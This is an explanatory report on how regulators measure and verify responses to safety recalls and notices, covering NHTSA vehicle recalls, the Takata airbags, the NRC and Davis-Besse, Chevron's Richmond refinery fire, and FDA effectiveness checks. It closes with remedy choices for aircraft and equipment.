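NHTSA's January 2025 study of completion rates found that major manufacturers had remedied 61 percent of the light vehicles they recalled from 2010 to 2022. The study measured completion at the fifth quarterly report, about 15 months after a remedy becomes available. The annual figure ranged from 52 percent for recalls begun in 2015 to 69 percent for those in 2022. NHTSA's *Report to Congress on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2021) gives an older figure of 60 percent, which covers only recalls from 2014 to 2018.

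The average hides a large difference between new and old vehicles. For recalls from 2018 to 2022, the rates were:

| Age of the oldest vehicle in the recall | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| 0–3 years | 84.1% |
| 4–9 years | 62.6% |
| 10 years or more | 34.2% |

The true difference is probably larger. Manufacturers report one total for each recall, so NHTSA has to classify the whole recall by its oldest vehicle, and more than half of recalls cover several model years. Suppose a recall covers equal numbers of two-year-old and 12-year-old cars, and 84 percent of the newer cars and 20 percent of the older ones get repaired. NHTSA would record the combined rate of 52 percent in the bottom row of the table.

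The rates by model year also fall as vehicles age. For recalls whose oldest vehicles were from model year 2015, the rate was about 75 percent if the recall began in 2018 and 42 percent if it began in 2022. An appendix to the same study gives 71 and 38 percent for what appear to be the same groups, so the individual figures are less reliable than the trend.

Owners of new cars tend to visit franchised dealers for warranty work and servicing, and the dealers have their contact details. As cars age, they change hands and go to independent garages. NHTSA considers this a likely explanation but has no data on how much each cause contributes.

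NHTSA warns against using recall completion rates to conclude that any manufacturer did better than another. Large recalls dominate a manufacturer's average, so a single recall of old cars can pull down a whole year's figure. Subaru's average for 2018 to 2022 was above 80 percent and BMW's was 49 percent, but rates can change sharply from year to year. Mercedes-Benz went from 24.5 percent for its 2019 recalls to 90.3 percent for its 2020 recalls, and BMW dropped from 83.6 percent in 2021 to 29.5 percent in 2022.

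Completion rates also tend to be lower when owners wait longer for a remedy. The rate was roughly 67 percent when manufacturers told owners within 60 days of the defect report that a remedy was available, compared with about 45 percent when they took a year. Frustrated owners may stop trying, but recalls with long delays may also differ in other ways, such as involving older cars.

### How NHTSA looks for weak recalls

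Old cars normally have low repair rates, so NHTSA compares each recall's rate with the one a statistical model predicts for it. The agency tested 13 characteristics of 3,297 past recalls, including the number of vehicles, the type of part, and whether the description of the risk contained words such as "fire" or "death". The predictors that stood out were the age of the oldest vehicle, the manufacturer, and the delay before a remedy became available.

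NHTSA used these three inputs in a gradient boosted regression, which combines many simple decision trees into one prediction. It calculated the expected rate for all 3,024 combinations and put the results in a lookup table. Staff can find the expected rate for, for example, a ten-year-old Ford with a remedy available within 60 days, and compare it with the rate Ford reports. If a manufacturer reports a lower rate than expected, NHTSA may ask it to notify owners again or file additional reports. The agency can also order further notices.

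The prediction was within 10 percentage points of the actual rate for 61 percent of the recalls. If the other predictions were too high as often as too low, about one recall in five finishes more than 10 points below its prediction. A shortfall is therefore a good reason to ask the manufacturer questions, but weak evidence that it ran the recall badly.

A more serious limitation is that the model's predictions are based on the repair rates manufacturers have usually achieved, which are low for old cars. Suppose a recall of 20,000 new cars gets 70 percent of them repaired when the model predicts 84 percent, and a recall of a million old cars gets 36 percent repaired when the model predicts 34 percent. Comparing results with predictions would flag the first recall, which leaves 6,000 cars unrepaired, but not the second, which leaves 640,000 unrepaired.

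To find where the most danger remains, NHTSA would also need to know the risk per vehicle, and it does not grade recalls by severity. It does label some recalls "high-risk", but according to an earlier edition of the study, NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), the label covers any recall of more than 150,000 light vehicles and any recall involving airbags.

### Why owners do not respond

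Many notices go to the wrong person. Manufacturers buy addresses that originate with state motor vehicle departments, but in older recalls up to 30 percent of the unrepaired vehicles change owner or address each year. At 30 percent a year, only about a third of a mailing list would still be correct after three years. In one trial, door-to-door canvassers found that nearly half of the registration information was wrong.

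Owners who do get the letter may misunderstand it. Recalled Takata airbags could explode and throw metal into the car, but some owners interviewed by the recalls' independent monitor thought that the airbag might only fail to inflate, or that a seatbelt would protect them. Others suspected the letter was a scam or a sales pitch. Some had received several notices and could not remember any of them.

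Even an owner who understands the danger has to give up time and perhaps the only car in the household to get the repair. In a 2018 survey by the monitor, 40 percent of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting it, and a 2024 survey by the consultancy Stout found about the same. Only half of the monitor's respondents would travel up to ten miles for the repair. Some owners also wrongly believe they will have to pay. Completion rates are very high when manufacturers can fix the defect by sending new software to the car, since the owner has almost nothing to do.

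GAO found from a literature review and interviews that owners are more likely to act when they think a defect is dangerous. But adding whether a recall's description mentioned death, injury or fire did little to improve NHTSA's model. Both findings can be right, because descriptions of minor problems also use such words. A wrong tyre-pressure label, for example, can in theory lead to a crash, but few owners would take time off work to have it corrected. The monitor found that words like "kill" and "explode" prompted more action than "defective" or "faulty".

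Who sends a recall notice also seems to affect repair rates. In 2019 several state motor vehicle departments put their logos on letters to about 4.6 million owners of cars with Takata airbags, and repair rates in some states rose by more than 300 percent. A joint notice from a carmaker and an insurer did 350 percent better than the carmaker's usual notices. Such percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rate. If an ordinary notice gets one car in 100 repaired, a 350 percent increase raises that to 4.5, which is a real improvement but leaves more than 95 unrepaired.

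Under a federal grant programme, four states notified owners of 9.5 million open recalls, mostly when they renewed their registration. Nearly 2 million of those recalls, or about 21 percent, led to repairs while the programmes ran. Maryland reported a repair rate of about 37 percent. Almost half of its repairs were for recalls at least two years old, which suggests that the notices reached owners whom earlier letters had missed.

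Some of these owners would have had the repair anyway, but without a comparison group there is no way to tell how many. NHTSA admits that its field lacks the kind of peer-reviewed research on changing behaviour that exists for smoking or seatbelts. A state could measure the effect of its letters cheaply by sending them in random order over a year and comparing repair rates between owners who had received one and owners still waiting.

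### The Takata airbags

The recalls of airbags made by the Japanese supplier Takata were the largest test of how far extra effort can raise the number of vehicles repaired. By September 2023 the airbags had killed 27 people in the United States and injured more than 400, and the recalls had grown to 67 million airbags in vehicles from 19 manufacturers. Because there were not enough replacement parts for everyone at once, NHTSA took charge of the schedule in 2015 and ranked vehicles in priority groups by risk, starting with older cars and those exposed to long periods of heat and humidity.

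The former prosecutor John Buretta oversaw the work as independent monitor until December 2020. Under the programme, manufacturers contacted owners at least monthly through several channels, including certified mail, postcards, phone calls and social media. They wrote in English, Spanish and other languages, and used pictures to show the danger. They also offered towing, loan cars and repairs at the owner's home or workplace. One manufacturer told GAO that its mobile team did 31 percent of its monthly repairs.

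Progress was slow at first. Insurance Journal (2017), citing the monitor's findings, reported that 20 million of 31.5 million affected vehicles, or 64 percent, were still unrepaired in September 2017. Axios (2020) reported that by January 2020 manufacturers had replaced 36 million of about 56 million recalled airbags, and 15.9 million still had to be replaced. About 4 million were unaccounted for, probably because many of the cars had been scrapped or exported. The completion rate was 64 percent if the total includes these airbags and 69 percent if it doesn't. GAO put the rate at almost 80 percent in January 2024.

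This rate looks much better than the usual 61 percent, but it came after more than eight years, whereas NHTSA measures ordinary recalls after 15 months. Other old vehicles offer a fairer comparison. In early 2018, owners of certain 2006 Ford and Mazda pickup trucks received a "do not drive" warning. When repairs lagged, NHTSA made a second public appeal in *Low Completion Rates on 'Do Not Drive' Warning*. At the end of that year, NHTSA reported that the repair rate for the Ford Rangers under this warning had risen from 6 percent in January to 82 percent in October. It also reported a rate of 96 percent for the high-risk Hondas of model years 2001 to 2003.

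These trucks and cars were at least 12 years old, an age at which recalls typically get about a third of vehicles repaired. The results are strong evidence that manufacturers can get most old vehicles repaired if they try hard enough. They don't show which measure was most effective, because owners received warnings, repeated contact and offers of help at the same time. The Rangers' low starting point also exaggerates the warning's effect if the repair had only just become available.

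The effort was expensive, and manufacturers made it under NHTSA's orders. GAO found that six of the manufacturers it interviewed had since used some of the methods in other recalls. But most manufacturers still do not regularly look for new owners over the life of other recalls, although they did for Takata. Federal rules require only the first-class letter. Congress told NHTSA in 2015 to require electronic notices as well, and the agency was still working on the rule in April 2026.

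The Takata airbag recalls have continued for more than a decade because some vehicles remain unrepaired. In May 2024 CollisionWeek, a trade publication for repair shops, reported that CARFAX, which sells vehicle histories, had counted more than 6.4 million vehicles with unreplaced Takata airbags. The newest CARFAX count, from February 2026, is more than 5 million, according to Digital Dealer's *CARFAX* (2026). Scrapping probably accounts for part of the drop.

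That same month, FCA, the maker of Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram, told the owners of about 225,000 vehicles to stop driving them until they were repaired, though owners can still ignore the warning. CollisionWeek's *FCA Issues ‘Do Not Drive’ Warning for 225,000 Vehicles* (2026) reported that it covered all the company's vehicles with open Takata recalls.

### Tying the repair to registration

Some governments require owners to have recalled vehicles repaired. In Germany, the national regulator sends owners reminders, and those who still don't get the repair lose their vehicle's registration, according to NHTSA's outreach report. Manufacturers there must confirm that parts are available before they begin a recall.

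For the Takata airbags, the report describes temporary registration bans on unrepaired vehicles in Australia and Japan. Japan appears to have enforced its ban through the vehicle inspection, because the transport ministry's announcement refers to rejecting unrepaired vehicles at inspection. These descriptions are brief and second-hand, and they omit how often Germany actually withdraws a registration.

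Australia reported a completion rate of 99.9 percent, the highest in the report, which gives no rate for Germany or Japan. This rate is not necessarily comparable with the US figure of almost 80 percent, because NHTSA does not explain how Australia counted. If a regulator counts a vehicle as complete once the manufacturer has either repaired it or given up on it as scrapped or unreachable, the recall of 100,000 vehicles in the earlier example would be 73 percent complete with only 60,000 repairs. Even so, a ban very probably raised Australia's rate, since an owner who ignored every letter would eventually have to deal with the registration office.

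The main advantage of a registration check is that the manufacturer doesn't need the owner's current address, because whoever has the car must renew its registration to keep driving it legally. But the check is slow if owners renew only once a year, and it misses people who drive unregistered cars.

Some American states already restrict the use of vehicles with open recalls. California will not renew the registration of a car with an open emissions recall, but it does not apply this rule to safety recalls, such as those for airbags that might explode. Maryland forbids taxis and other for-hire vehicles to operate with open safety recalls. GAO found no other state with such a rule for ride-hailing cars. A 2015 bill in Congress would have made states require recall repairs before renewing a registration, but it did not become law.

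NHTSA objects that requiring the repair for registration would fall hardest on households with few other ways to travel, people who do not speak English, and owners of old cars, who tend to have lower incomes. They could lose their jobs if they lost their registration. They are also the most likely to be driving unrepaired cars, so they bear most of the risk if the repair stays voluntary.

Whether a ban's benefit outweighs its burden depends on how deadly the defect is. Suppose a ban would get nine-tenths of the 32,000 unrepaired vehicles in the example repaired. Owners would make 28,800 trips to a dealer, and nobody could legally drive the remaining 3,200 vehicles. If the defect kills one person a year for every 10,000 unrepaired vehicles, the ban prevents about 2.9 deaths a year, and the burden seems well worth it. If it kills one person a year for every 10 million, the same burden prevents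 one death in about 350 years.

A ban on every vehicle with an open recall would therefore be hard to defend. A ban limited to defects serious enough for a "do not drive" warning would be much easier to defend, provided that dealers have the parts and the manufacturer offers towing, a loan car or a repair at home. For other defects, the notices that Maryland and other states sent with registration renewals reached many of the owners a ban would affect, without taking any cars off the road.

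## Demanding written answers and inspecting industrial plants

A nuclear regulator can make every plant operator answer a notice in writing, because it deals with only a few dozen companies and an accident at any of their plants could be catastrophic. NHTSA cannot do the same with millions of car owners when a recall is open. Operators' answers show who has read the notice and what they plan to do, but an operator can be mistaken or lie, so someone also has to check the answers.

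### Which notices a plant must answer

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sends plants four main kinds of notice. The table combines the NRC's definitions with those in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #10*, a guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

| Notice | Purpose | Does the plant have to reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Passes on lessons from events at other plants | No |
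| Regulatory issue summary | Explains the NRC's position, or invites plants to volunteer information | No |
| Generic letter | Requests information or action on a less urgent problem | Usually |
| Bulletin | Requests information or action on an urgent problem | Yes |

The NRC can send an urgent bulletin without first asking for public comment, according to its *Generic Communication Products*. Section 50.54(f) of the NRC's regulations requires reactor licence holders to reply. When the NRC asks, they must send written statements, signed under oath or affirmation, to help it decide whether to change, suspend or revoke the licence. The NRC needs an order or another binding requirement to compel the work that a bulletin recommends.

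Nuclear companies have complained that the NRC overuses this power. According to an NRC paper (1999), they believed that citing section 50.54(f) so often, regardless of the question's importance, creates an unrealistic sense of urgency. They also saw little difference between bulletins and generic letters. The complaint about overuse is reasonable, because engineers drafting sworn answers to minor questions have less time for the plant.

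However, notices that require no answer are easy to neglect. In 1987 the NRC added two cases to an information notice about boric acid, a chemical in reactor cooling water that can corrode steel. In both, leaking acid had eaten into a reactor lid. Plants that received the notice did not have to reply or act. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* found that the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio included little of this experience in its corrosion programme until May 2002, by which time acid had eaten through the steel of its own reactor lid.

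### Bulletin 2001-01

The lid, called the reactor head, is a steel dome more than six inches thick. About 69 metal tubes, called nozzles, pass through it so that control rods can enter the reactor. If a nozzle cracks along its length, cooling water can seep out and leave boric acid on the head. A crack running around the nozzle is more dangerous because the nozzle could break off and let the reactor's cooling water escape.

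In early 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found several nozzles with cracks around them. That August, in Bulletin 2001-01, the NRC asked operators of reactors of this general type about the condition of their nozzles and their plans for inspecting them. It recommended that the most susceptible plants be inspected by 31 December.

Davis-Besse was one of those plants, but its operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to delay the inspection until the reactor shut down for refuelling in spring 2002. By the end of November 2001, inspections had found cracked nozzles at all six of the other US reactors from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A cautious rule of thumb, which adds one imaginary reactor with cracks and one without to the six real ones, puts the chance that Davis-Besse also had cracks at seven in eight.

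The NRC began drafting an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year. FirstEnergy responded with more information about its past inspections of the head. It said that the boric acid there came from leaking joints higher up and that the inspections had found no sign of leaking nozzles. NRC staff questioned how thorough those inspections had been but did not examine the evidence independently. They let the reactor run until 16 February 2002, provided that FirstEnergy took steps to reduce the risk in the meantime and then examined every nozzle with methods that can find hidden cracks.

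The examination found cracks in several nozzles. One nozzle tipped sideways as a repair machine withdrew from it, which should have been impossible in solid steel. Workers then found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches beside it. The acid had corroded through all 6.63 inches of steel, and the reactor's pressure was being held in only by a thin stainless-steel lining that was not designed for that purpose.

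The bulletin led to the discovery, since FirstEnergy was inspecting the nozzles in response to it. An inspection in December, 47 days earlier, would probably have found nearly the same hole. Tests had shown that leaking acid could corrode steel at about four inches a year, which is only half an inch in 47 days. But the NRC had relied on answers it had not checked when it allowed the reactor to run for those extra days with a badly weakened head.

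In a 2006 agreement with the US Justice Department, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC in some of those answers to keep the plant running past 31 December. The company agreed to pay $28 million. Requiring formal answers helped the authorities punish the deception, but it had not stopped employees from attempting it.

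### What inspectors could have checked

Nobody could examine the head closely while the reactor was running, but inspectors could have examined the plant's records. The NRC task force found that its information about the earlier inspections differed from what FirstEnergy had told the agency. It concluded that if NRC staff had reviewed the same information in autumn 2001, they might have discovered that the reactor was running with leaking nozzles. Its report includes pictures from April 2000 of boric acid on the head.

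The NRC also had an inspector stationed at Davis-Besse who knew about the deposits at the start of that outage. He did not investigate them or tell his supervisor. Someone in Washington assessing FirstEnergy's answers could have learned about the deposits by phoning the site, if the inspector had remembered them and the caller had asked the right question.

The NRC had missed earlier chances to check. In 1988 it sent a generic letter about boric acid corrosion, and auditors later visited ten plants to see how they had responded. The auditors mostly read programme documents and talked to staff. They rated Davis-Besse satisfactory but recommended that it formally train the people who looked for acid and keep records of what they found. The NRC never checked whether the plant had done either, and the plant later found no evidence that it had. In 1991 the NRC also issued instructions for inspecting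 plants' programmes to control this corrosion. Inspectors never used them at Davis-Besse, and the agency withdrew them in 2001 because inspectors seldom used them at any plant.

In a second generic letter, in 1997, the NRC asked plants how they planned to monitor nozzle cracking. Davis-Besse adopted a collective answer from the owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors. The owners' group expected its members to inspect their reactor heads more carefully and clear away boric acid so that new leaks would show. It left these expectations out of the answer it sent to the NRC, and Davis-Besse did not do the work effectively. The NRC closed the matter in 1999 without inspecting the plant, in a letter that closely followed a template.

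The agency gave its inspectors instructions for following up Bulletin 2001-01, but these didn't cover boric acid, which was corroding the reactor head. An inspector could have completed the assignment without considering it.

French regulators had relied less on operators' plans. After a nozzle leaked at the Bugey plant in 1991, they required electrical tests for cracks even where operators had seen no sign of any. They also required operators to remove the insulation and look at the reactor head during every outage. Six years later, the NRC was still asking American operators about their plans, and Davis-Besse's operator did not intend to examine the plant's nozzles in detail until 2002.

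Because the task force knew where the damage was, the missed checks look more obvious than they were at the time. Between 1980 and early 2002, the NRC issued 17 notices about boric acid leaks or corrosion. Visiting all 73 plants in the task force's sample after each notice would have taken about 1,240 inspections, or more than one a week for 22 years, on this subject alone. The task force recommended the more manageable policy of verifying what plants had done about significant bulletins and generic letters.

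The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* reports that senior managers endorsed 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations. The agency had already sent a new bulletin in March 2002 and, according to its correspondence page, tracked 15-day, 30-day and 60-day responses. When it sent another bulletin about reactor heads later that year, it issued instructions for inspecting them, which appear in the NRC's *News and Correspondence for 2002*.

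The NRC (2002) sent Davis-Besse itself a letter barring it from restarting without the agency's approval. The follow-up included reviews of 20 assessments by outside organisations, and the NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had corrected the organisational problems behind the damage.

### The warning of 1977

An earlier incident at Davis-Besse had also been an important warning. On 24 September 1977, 24 years before the bulletin, a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened and failed to close. Water was escaping, but the level rose in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure. The operators concluded that the system held too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that were refilling it. About 20 minutes later they realised what had happened and closed a backup valve. The reactor had been running at about 9 percent of full power, and its core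 was not damaged.

Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox recognised that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. In February 1978 one of them, Bert Dunn, urged the company to tell its customers when it was safe to shut off the pumps. Colleagues worried that his advice could cause other problems, and the company had still sent no guidance a year later.

On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The reactor was running at nearly full power. The operators misread the rising level in the same way and cut back the emergency pumps. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

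In 2001 the NRC asked the right plants about a known danger but did not check their answers. After the 1977 event, no one questioned the other plants. Asking each plant what its operators would do if the water level rose while the pressure fell might have exposed the problem at Three Mile Island, because an honest answer would probably have been that they would cut back the pumps. An information notice about a sticking valve would have been less likely to expose it, since a maintenance engineer could have read the notice and concluded that the plant's own valve was working.

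### Chevron's advice to its own refineries

Large companies also send safety advice to their own plants, where no outside regulator may know about it. On 6 August 2012 a pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and the escaping oil caught fire. The fire endangered 19 employees, and about 15,000 people sought medical attention, according to AIHA's *CSB Drafts Recommendations to Improve Refinery Safety*. (The CSB is the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.)

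The pipe had thinned through sulfidation corrosion, in which sulphur compounds in hot oil attack steel. Steel with little silicon corrodes faster this way, and the pieces of an old carbon-steel pipe can contain different amounts of silicon. A thickness reading from one piece may therefore be a poor guide to the next. If one of 50 components is dangerously thin, measuring ten at random gives a one in five chance of finding it.

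Chevron's technical specialists had recommended that refineries inspect every component of pipes prone to uneven sulfidation. The Richmond refinery had not done this on the line that ruptured. The CSB (2017) reports that Chevron had no formal process to ensure that each refinery carried out the recommended inspections.

Claims Journal's *U.S. Board Tells Chevron to Check Refineries for Damage* (2013) reported that Chevron had failed to act on six recommendations over ten years to inspect the line more or replace it with better pipe. Near the rupture, the pipe's walls had thinned from a third of an inch (about 8 mm) to less than 1 mm. ISHN's *CSB* (2013) reported the CSB's conclusion that following the company's own advice to upgrade the pipe could have prevented the accident.

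Chevron's El Segundo refinery had already fitted stainless steel in the same section of a nearly identical unit in 2001, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB draft report says neglect led to Chevron Richmond refinery fire*. But the CSB later reported that a sample of El Segundo's piping had thinned from 0.322 to 0.12 inches. The sample presumably came from a section that still had the older steel. Chevron's head office could have compared the two refineries by asking each to list its at-risk pipes, the components it had measured and its reasons for leaving any out.

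A company's ordinary safety reviews can't be relied on to fill this gap. Chevron's teams looked for hazards using their members' judgement and experience, so they would identify sulfidation only if someone on the team knew about it, according to a second summary from the CSB (2017).

California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, spent a total of 150 inspector hours on three planned inspections at Richmond between 2006 and the fire. Federal refinery inspections under a special programme took roughly 1,000 hours each, according to ISHN, about 20 times the Richmond average. More hours would have improved the chance of finding the thin pipe, but inspectors would still have had to pick it out from a whole refinery. Asking to see advice that the refinery had not followed could have led them to it much faster.

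After the fire Cal/OSHA issued 25 citations to Chevron.

### How the CSB tracks its recommendations

The CSB can't fine companies or order them to do anything, so it has to persuade recipients to follow its recommendations. It gives each recommendation a number and a public status. When a recipient describes what it has done, CSB staff evaluate the response and the board decides whether to change the status.

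One CSB recommendation, issued in January 2015, addressed the specialists' neglected advice. It asked Chevron to make someone responsible for deciding which advice refineries had to follow, and to track the work until it was finished. The CSB closed it in December 2017 as "Closed – Acceptable Action". An urgent recommendation from April 2013, that Chevron review how equipment could deteriorate, did not reach the same status until March 2017. These dates show when the CSB accepted the work, which Chevron may have finished earlier.

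The CSB also closes recommendations for other reasons. A recipient may refuse or never respond, or its plant may shut down. Suppose an investigating body has issued 100 recommendations:

| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| Closed because the recipient took acceptable action | 65 |
| Closed because the recipient refused or did not respond | 10 |
| Closed because the recommendation no longer applies | 5 |
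| Open, with acceptable progress | 12 |
| Open, with no acceptable response | 8 |

The body could report that it has closed 80 percent of its recommendations, although recipients have acted on only 65 percent, or 68 percent excluding the five that no longer apply. Giving up on the eight recipients that have not responded acceptably would raise the closure rate to 88 percent without making anything safer.

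Even an acceptable action may not directly involve the equipment. Chevron could satisfy the recommendation about its specialists' advice by setting up a good tracking system. Someone would then have to check a few of that system's entries against the pipes to learn whether refineries had measured every component of the pipes at risk.

### How many recipients to contact

The NRC can question every reactor operator, but a food or medicine may have gone to thousands of shops. The US Food and Drug Administration has a five-level scale for deciding how many recipients of a recall notice to contact. The recalling company normally makes these effectiveness checks itself. FindLaw's *§ 21.7.42 Recall strategy* lists the levels, and the last two columns of the table apply them to a small group and a large one.

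| Level | Share of recipients contacted | Out of 60 | Out of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All | 60 | 6,000 |
| B | More than 10 percent but not all, decided case by case | 7 to 59 | 601 to 5,999 |
| C | 10 percent | 6 | 600 |
| D | 2 percent | About 1 | 120 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

As with small fleets of aircraft, an issuer has to check a larger share of a small group. An issuer that contacts one plant out of 60 learns almost nothing about the other 59. For a few operators with dangerous equipment, only Level A makes sense.

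The agency also makes its own audit checks, using a table that takes group size into account. The FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* recommends these numbers for food recalls. Class I recalls cover products that could well cause serious harm or death, and Class II recalls cover less dangerous products.

| Businesses supplied directly | Likely Class II | Likely Class I, or Class II with injuries | Outbreak, or Class I with injuries |
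|---|---|---|---|
| 16–25 | 5 | 8 | All |
| 91–150 | 20 | 32 | 50 |
| 151–280 | 32 | 50 | 80 |
| More than 500 | 50 | 80 | 200 |

The number of checks stops rising above 500 businesses, partly because the checks are unplanned work for staff. Staff should normally assign them within ten working days after businesses are told of the recall, and inspectors have another ten working days to complete them.

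The manual also sets a lenient pass mark. In a likely Class I recall with 200 direct customers, staff would check 50. The notification passes if no more than ten of those report that the company failed to notify them properly. A company that had failed to notify a fifth of its customers would pass nearly 60 percent of the time. The manual's stated quality limit is the same for likely Class I and Class II recalls, but its table allows ten failures in 50 checks for Class I and 14 for Class II.

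When notification fails, staff discuss improvements with the company and then order additional checks, half as many as in the original round. This pass mark measures only whether the company told its customers. A shop that received the notice and kept selling the product would be a different kind of failure. A regulator that used this scale for industrial plants would need a separate, much stricter pass mark for whether the work was done.

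### Letters, calls and visits

Checking by letter takes the issuer little work. The FDA's *Methods for Conducting Recall Effectiveness Checks* (1978) describes sending a questionnaire with a stamped return envelope, then following up two or three weeks later with anyone who has not replied. Email costs much less than post and can confirm delivery automatically, according to the FDA's *Using Electronic Means to Distribute Certain Product Information*.

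Callers can make sure they reach the right person and can ask follow-up questions. Visitors can also find out what happened to a business that has moved or closed, and can sometimes check the answers against what is on the shelves. Under the agency's current manual, staff should preferably visit, especially for Class I recalls, but may have to telephone if resources are limited.

In 1995 government evaluators asked pharmacies the same questions by phone and in person. A manufacturer had recalled test strips that could give people with diabetes false blood sugar readings. The agency then mailed a notice to about 66,000 pharmacies, asking them to remove the strips and put up a warning for customers. HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Urgent Notice* (1996) reports the results:

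| Answer | 279 pharmacies by phone | 183 pharmacies by visit |
|---|---|---|
| Received the notice | 67% | 56% |
| Of those, checked for recalled strips and removed any | 84% | 71% |
| Of those, put up the warning | 29% | 13% |

Multiplying the first and last rows shows that about 19 percent of all the pharmacies telephoned claimed to have put up the warning, compared with 7 percent of those visited. People may be less willing to claim they have put up a sign when the visitor can look for it. But the phone survey covered the whole country and the visits covered only nine metropolitan areas, so differences between city pharmacies and others could explain some of the gap. Phoning the pharmacies and then visiting the same ones would have been a better test.

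The survey also showed that a low number of returned letters is poor evidence that pharmacists know about a notice. Fewer than 1,000 of the 66,000 notices came back, which the agency took as a sign that the post had worked, but at least a third of the pharmacists knew nothing about the notice. The letters may have reached the shops but not the pharmacists. The visitors found recalled strips on sale in only one pharmacy, though not every shop stocked the affected brands, and some may have sold their supply before the notice arrived.

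None of these sources gives the cost of each method, but an invented example shows how to choose between them. Suppose a regulator tells 60 plants to inspect a pipe, and 12 fail to do it. Six of the 12 admit this in their written answers, and the other six wrongly report that they have inspected it. Reading a written answer costs the regulator $200, and a thorough visit costs $20,000.

The letters cost $12,000 and reveal six uninspected pipes, or $2,000 per pipe found. Visiting the 54 plants that reported finishing would cost $1.08 million and reveal the other six, or $180,000 per pipe found. If an uninspected pipe has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 billion accident, finding it is worth about $1 million, and the regulator should visit every plant. If the accident would cost only $10 million, finding the pipe is worth $10,000, and the visits would cost far more than they save.

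As a middle option, the regulator could visit ten of the 54 at random for $200,000. It would have about a 73 percent chance of catching at least one false report, and catching one would justify visiting the rest. It could also make the written answers harder to get wrong by requiring measurements, dates and photographs with them. Davis-Besse already had pictures of its reactor head, and the NRC could have asked for them with the answers to its bulletin.

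## Fixing equipment in the field or changing the design

The more a remedy depends on operators, the more an issuer has to check. The cracking bracket in the first worked example needed an inspection every 100 flight hours, so an aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would need 30 inspections a year, any of which mechanics could miss. An aircraft built with the thicker bracket doesn't need these inspections. The table starts with the remedies that need the operator's attention most often.

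| Remedy | What must go right | How long the old design survives | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or new procedure | People must remember it and follow it every time | As long as the equipment | The issuer can send it within days, and it needs no parts |
| Repeated inspection | Mechanics must look on time, and the damage must show before the part fails | As long as the equipment | It finds the units that are actually failing |
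| Replacement when worn | Someone must notice the wear in time and fit the new version | Often decades | It adds little cost or downtime |
| Retrofit by a date | Parts and workshops must be available, and every owner must comply | Until the deadline | The work ends, and someone can count it |
| Change in new production only | The factory must make the change | Until the last old unit retires | Operators have nothing to do |
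| Remote change by the issuer | The unit must connect and install it, and the change must be sound | Days or weeks on connected units | It is fast, and the issuer can see which units have it |

This is not an order of expense, because a retrofit can cost an operator more than years of inspections.

### Warnings and repeated inspections

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Dassault Aviation Airplanes* (2026) requires a new procedure in the flight manual of certain Falcon 2000EX business jets. On one of these jets, the main electrical circuits fed by two generators had failed together after the crew extended the flaps on approach. An inspector can easily confirm that the manual has the new text, but it is much harder to confirm that a crew would follow it during a real failure. New instructions for pilots did not prevent the second 737 MAX crash, which happened while Boeing was still working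 on the software.

Repeated inspection suits damage that develops slowly and may return, such as corrosion. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026) requires repeated inspections of a plate that holds a satellite antenna on older 747s.

Inspecting more often catches more cracks. Suppose a crack becomes visible 1,000 flights before a part breaks, and an inspection finds 80 percent of visible cracks. Mechanics who inspect every 1,000 flights get one chance and miss 20 percent. If each inspection is independent, they miss 4 percent when they inspect every 500 flights and about 0.2 percent when they inspect every 250. But if the task card leaves out the check, as the contractor said UPS's instructions for the MD-11 did, mechanics will miss the crack however short the interval.

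Shorter inspection intervals also take aircraft out of service more often. Israel's aviation authority objected to a proposed directive that multiplied the intervals for some converted 767 freighters by 0.10, according to the Federal Register. The authority could not see where the factor came from and said operators would find it very challenging. An operator facing ten times as many inspections may well prefer a permanent repair, if one exists.

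### Waiting for the old part to wear out

If owners replace a faulty part only when it wears out, the retrofit can take longer than the equipment lasts. Suppose 1,000 machines have the faulty part, and each year 3 percent of the remaining faulty parts wear out and are replaced with the new version. After n years, 1,000 × 0.97ⁿ machines still have the old one.

| Years | Old parts left if owners wait for wear | Old parts left under a two-year retrofit order, if every owner obeys |
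|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 500 |
| 2 | 941 | 0 |
| 10 | 737 | 0 |
| 20 | 544 | 0 |
| 30 | 401 | 0 |

After ten years, 74 percent of the machines still have the old part. Total exposure over that time is about 8,600 machine-years, compared with 1,000 under the retrofit order if owners replace the part at an even pace. Some owners will ignore an order, but even if 50 machines never got the new part, exposure would be only 1,450.

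If shops are still allowed to fit the old version and do so half the time, only 1.5 percent of machines change over each year, and 86 percent still have the old part after ten years. A steady replacement rate of 3 percent a year is also a simplification. If the machines are all new and the part usually lasts 30 years, owners will replace very few parts in the first decade.

Waiting for the old part to wear out still makes sense when it is only slightly worse than the new one and gives plenty of warning before it fails. It is a poor remedy for a hidden crack, because the owner may not know the part needs replacing until it breaks. The FAA can also order replacement on little evidence. *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Helicopters* (2026) required owners of several AS350 models to replace the affected fittings after a single report of a gap between bolted parts in the gearbox mounting, and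 the agency took comments afterwards.

### The redesigned MD-11 bearing

According to Aviation Week, Boeing began recommending the MD-11 bearing without a groove in 2008, but by 2011 it recommended the part only as a replacement for a bearing found unserviceable. Airlines could still fit the old type, so they could stock both part numbers and issue either one.

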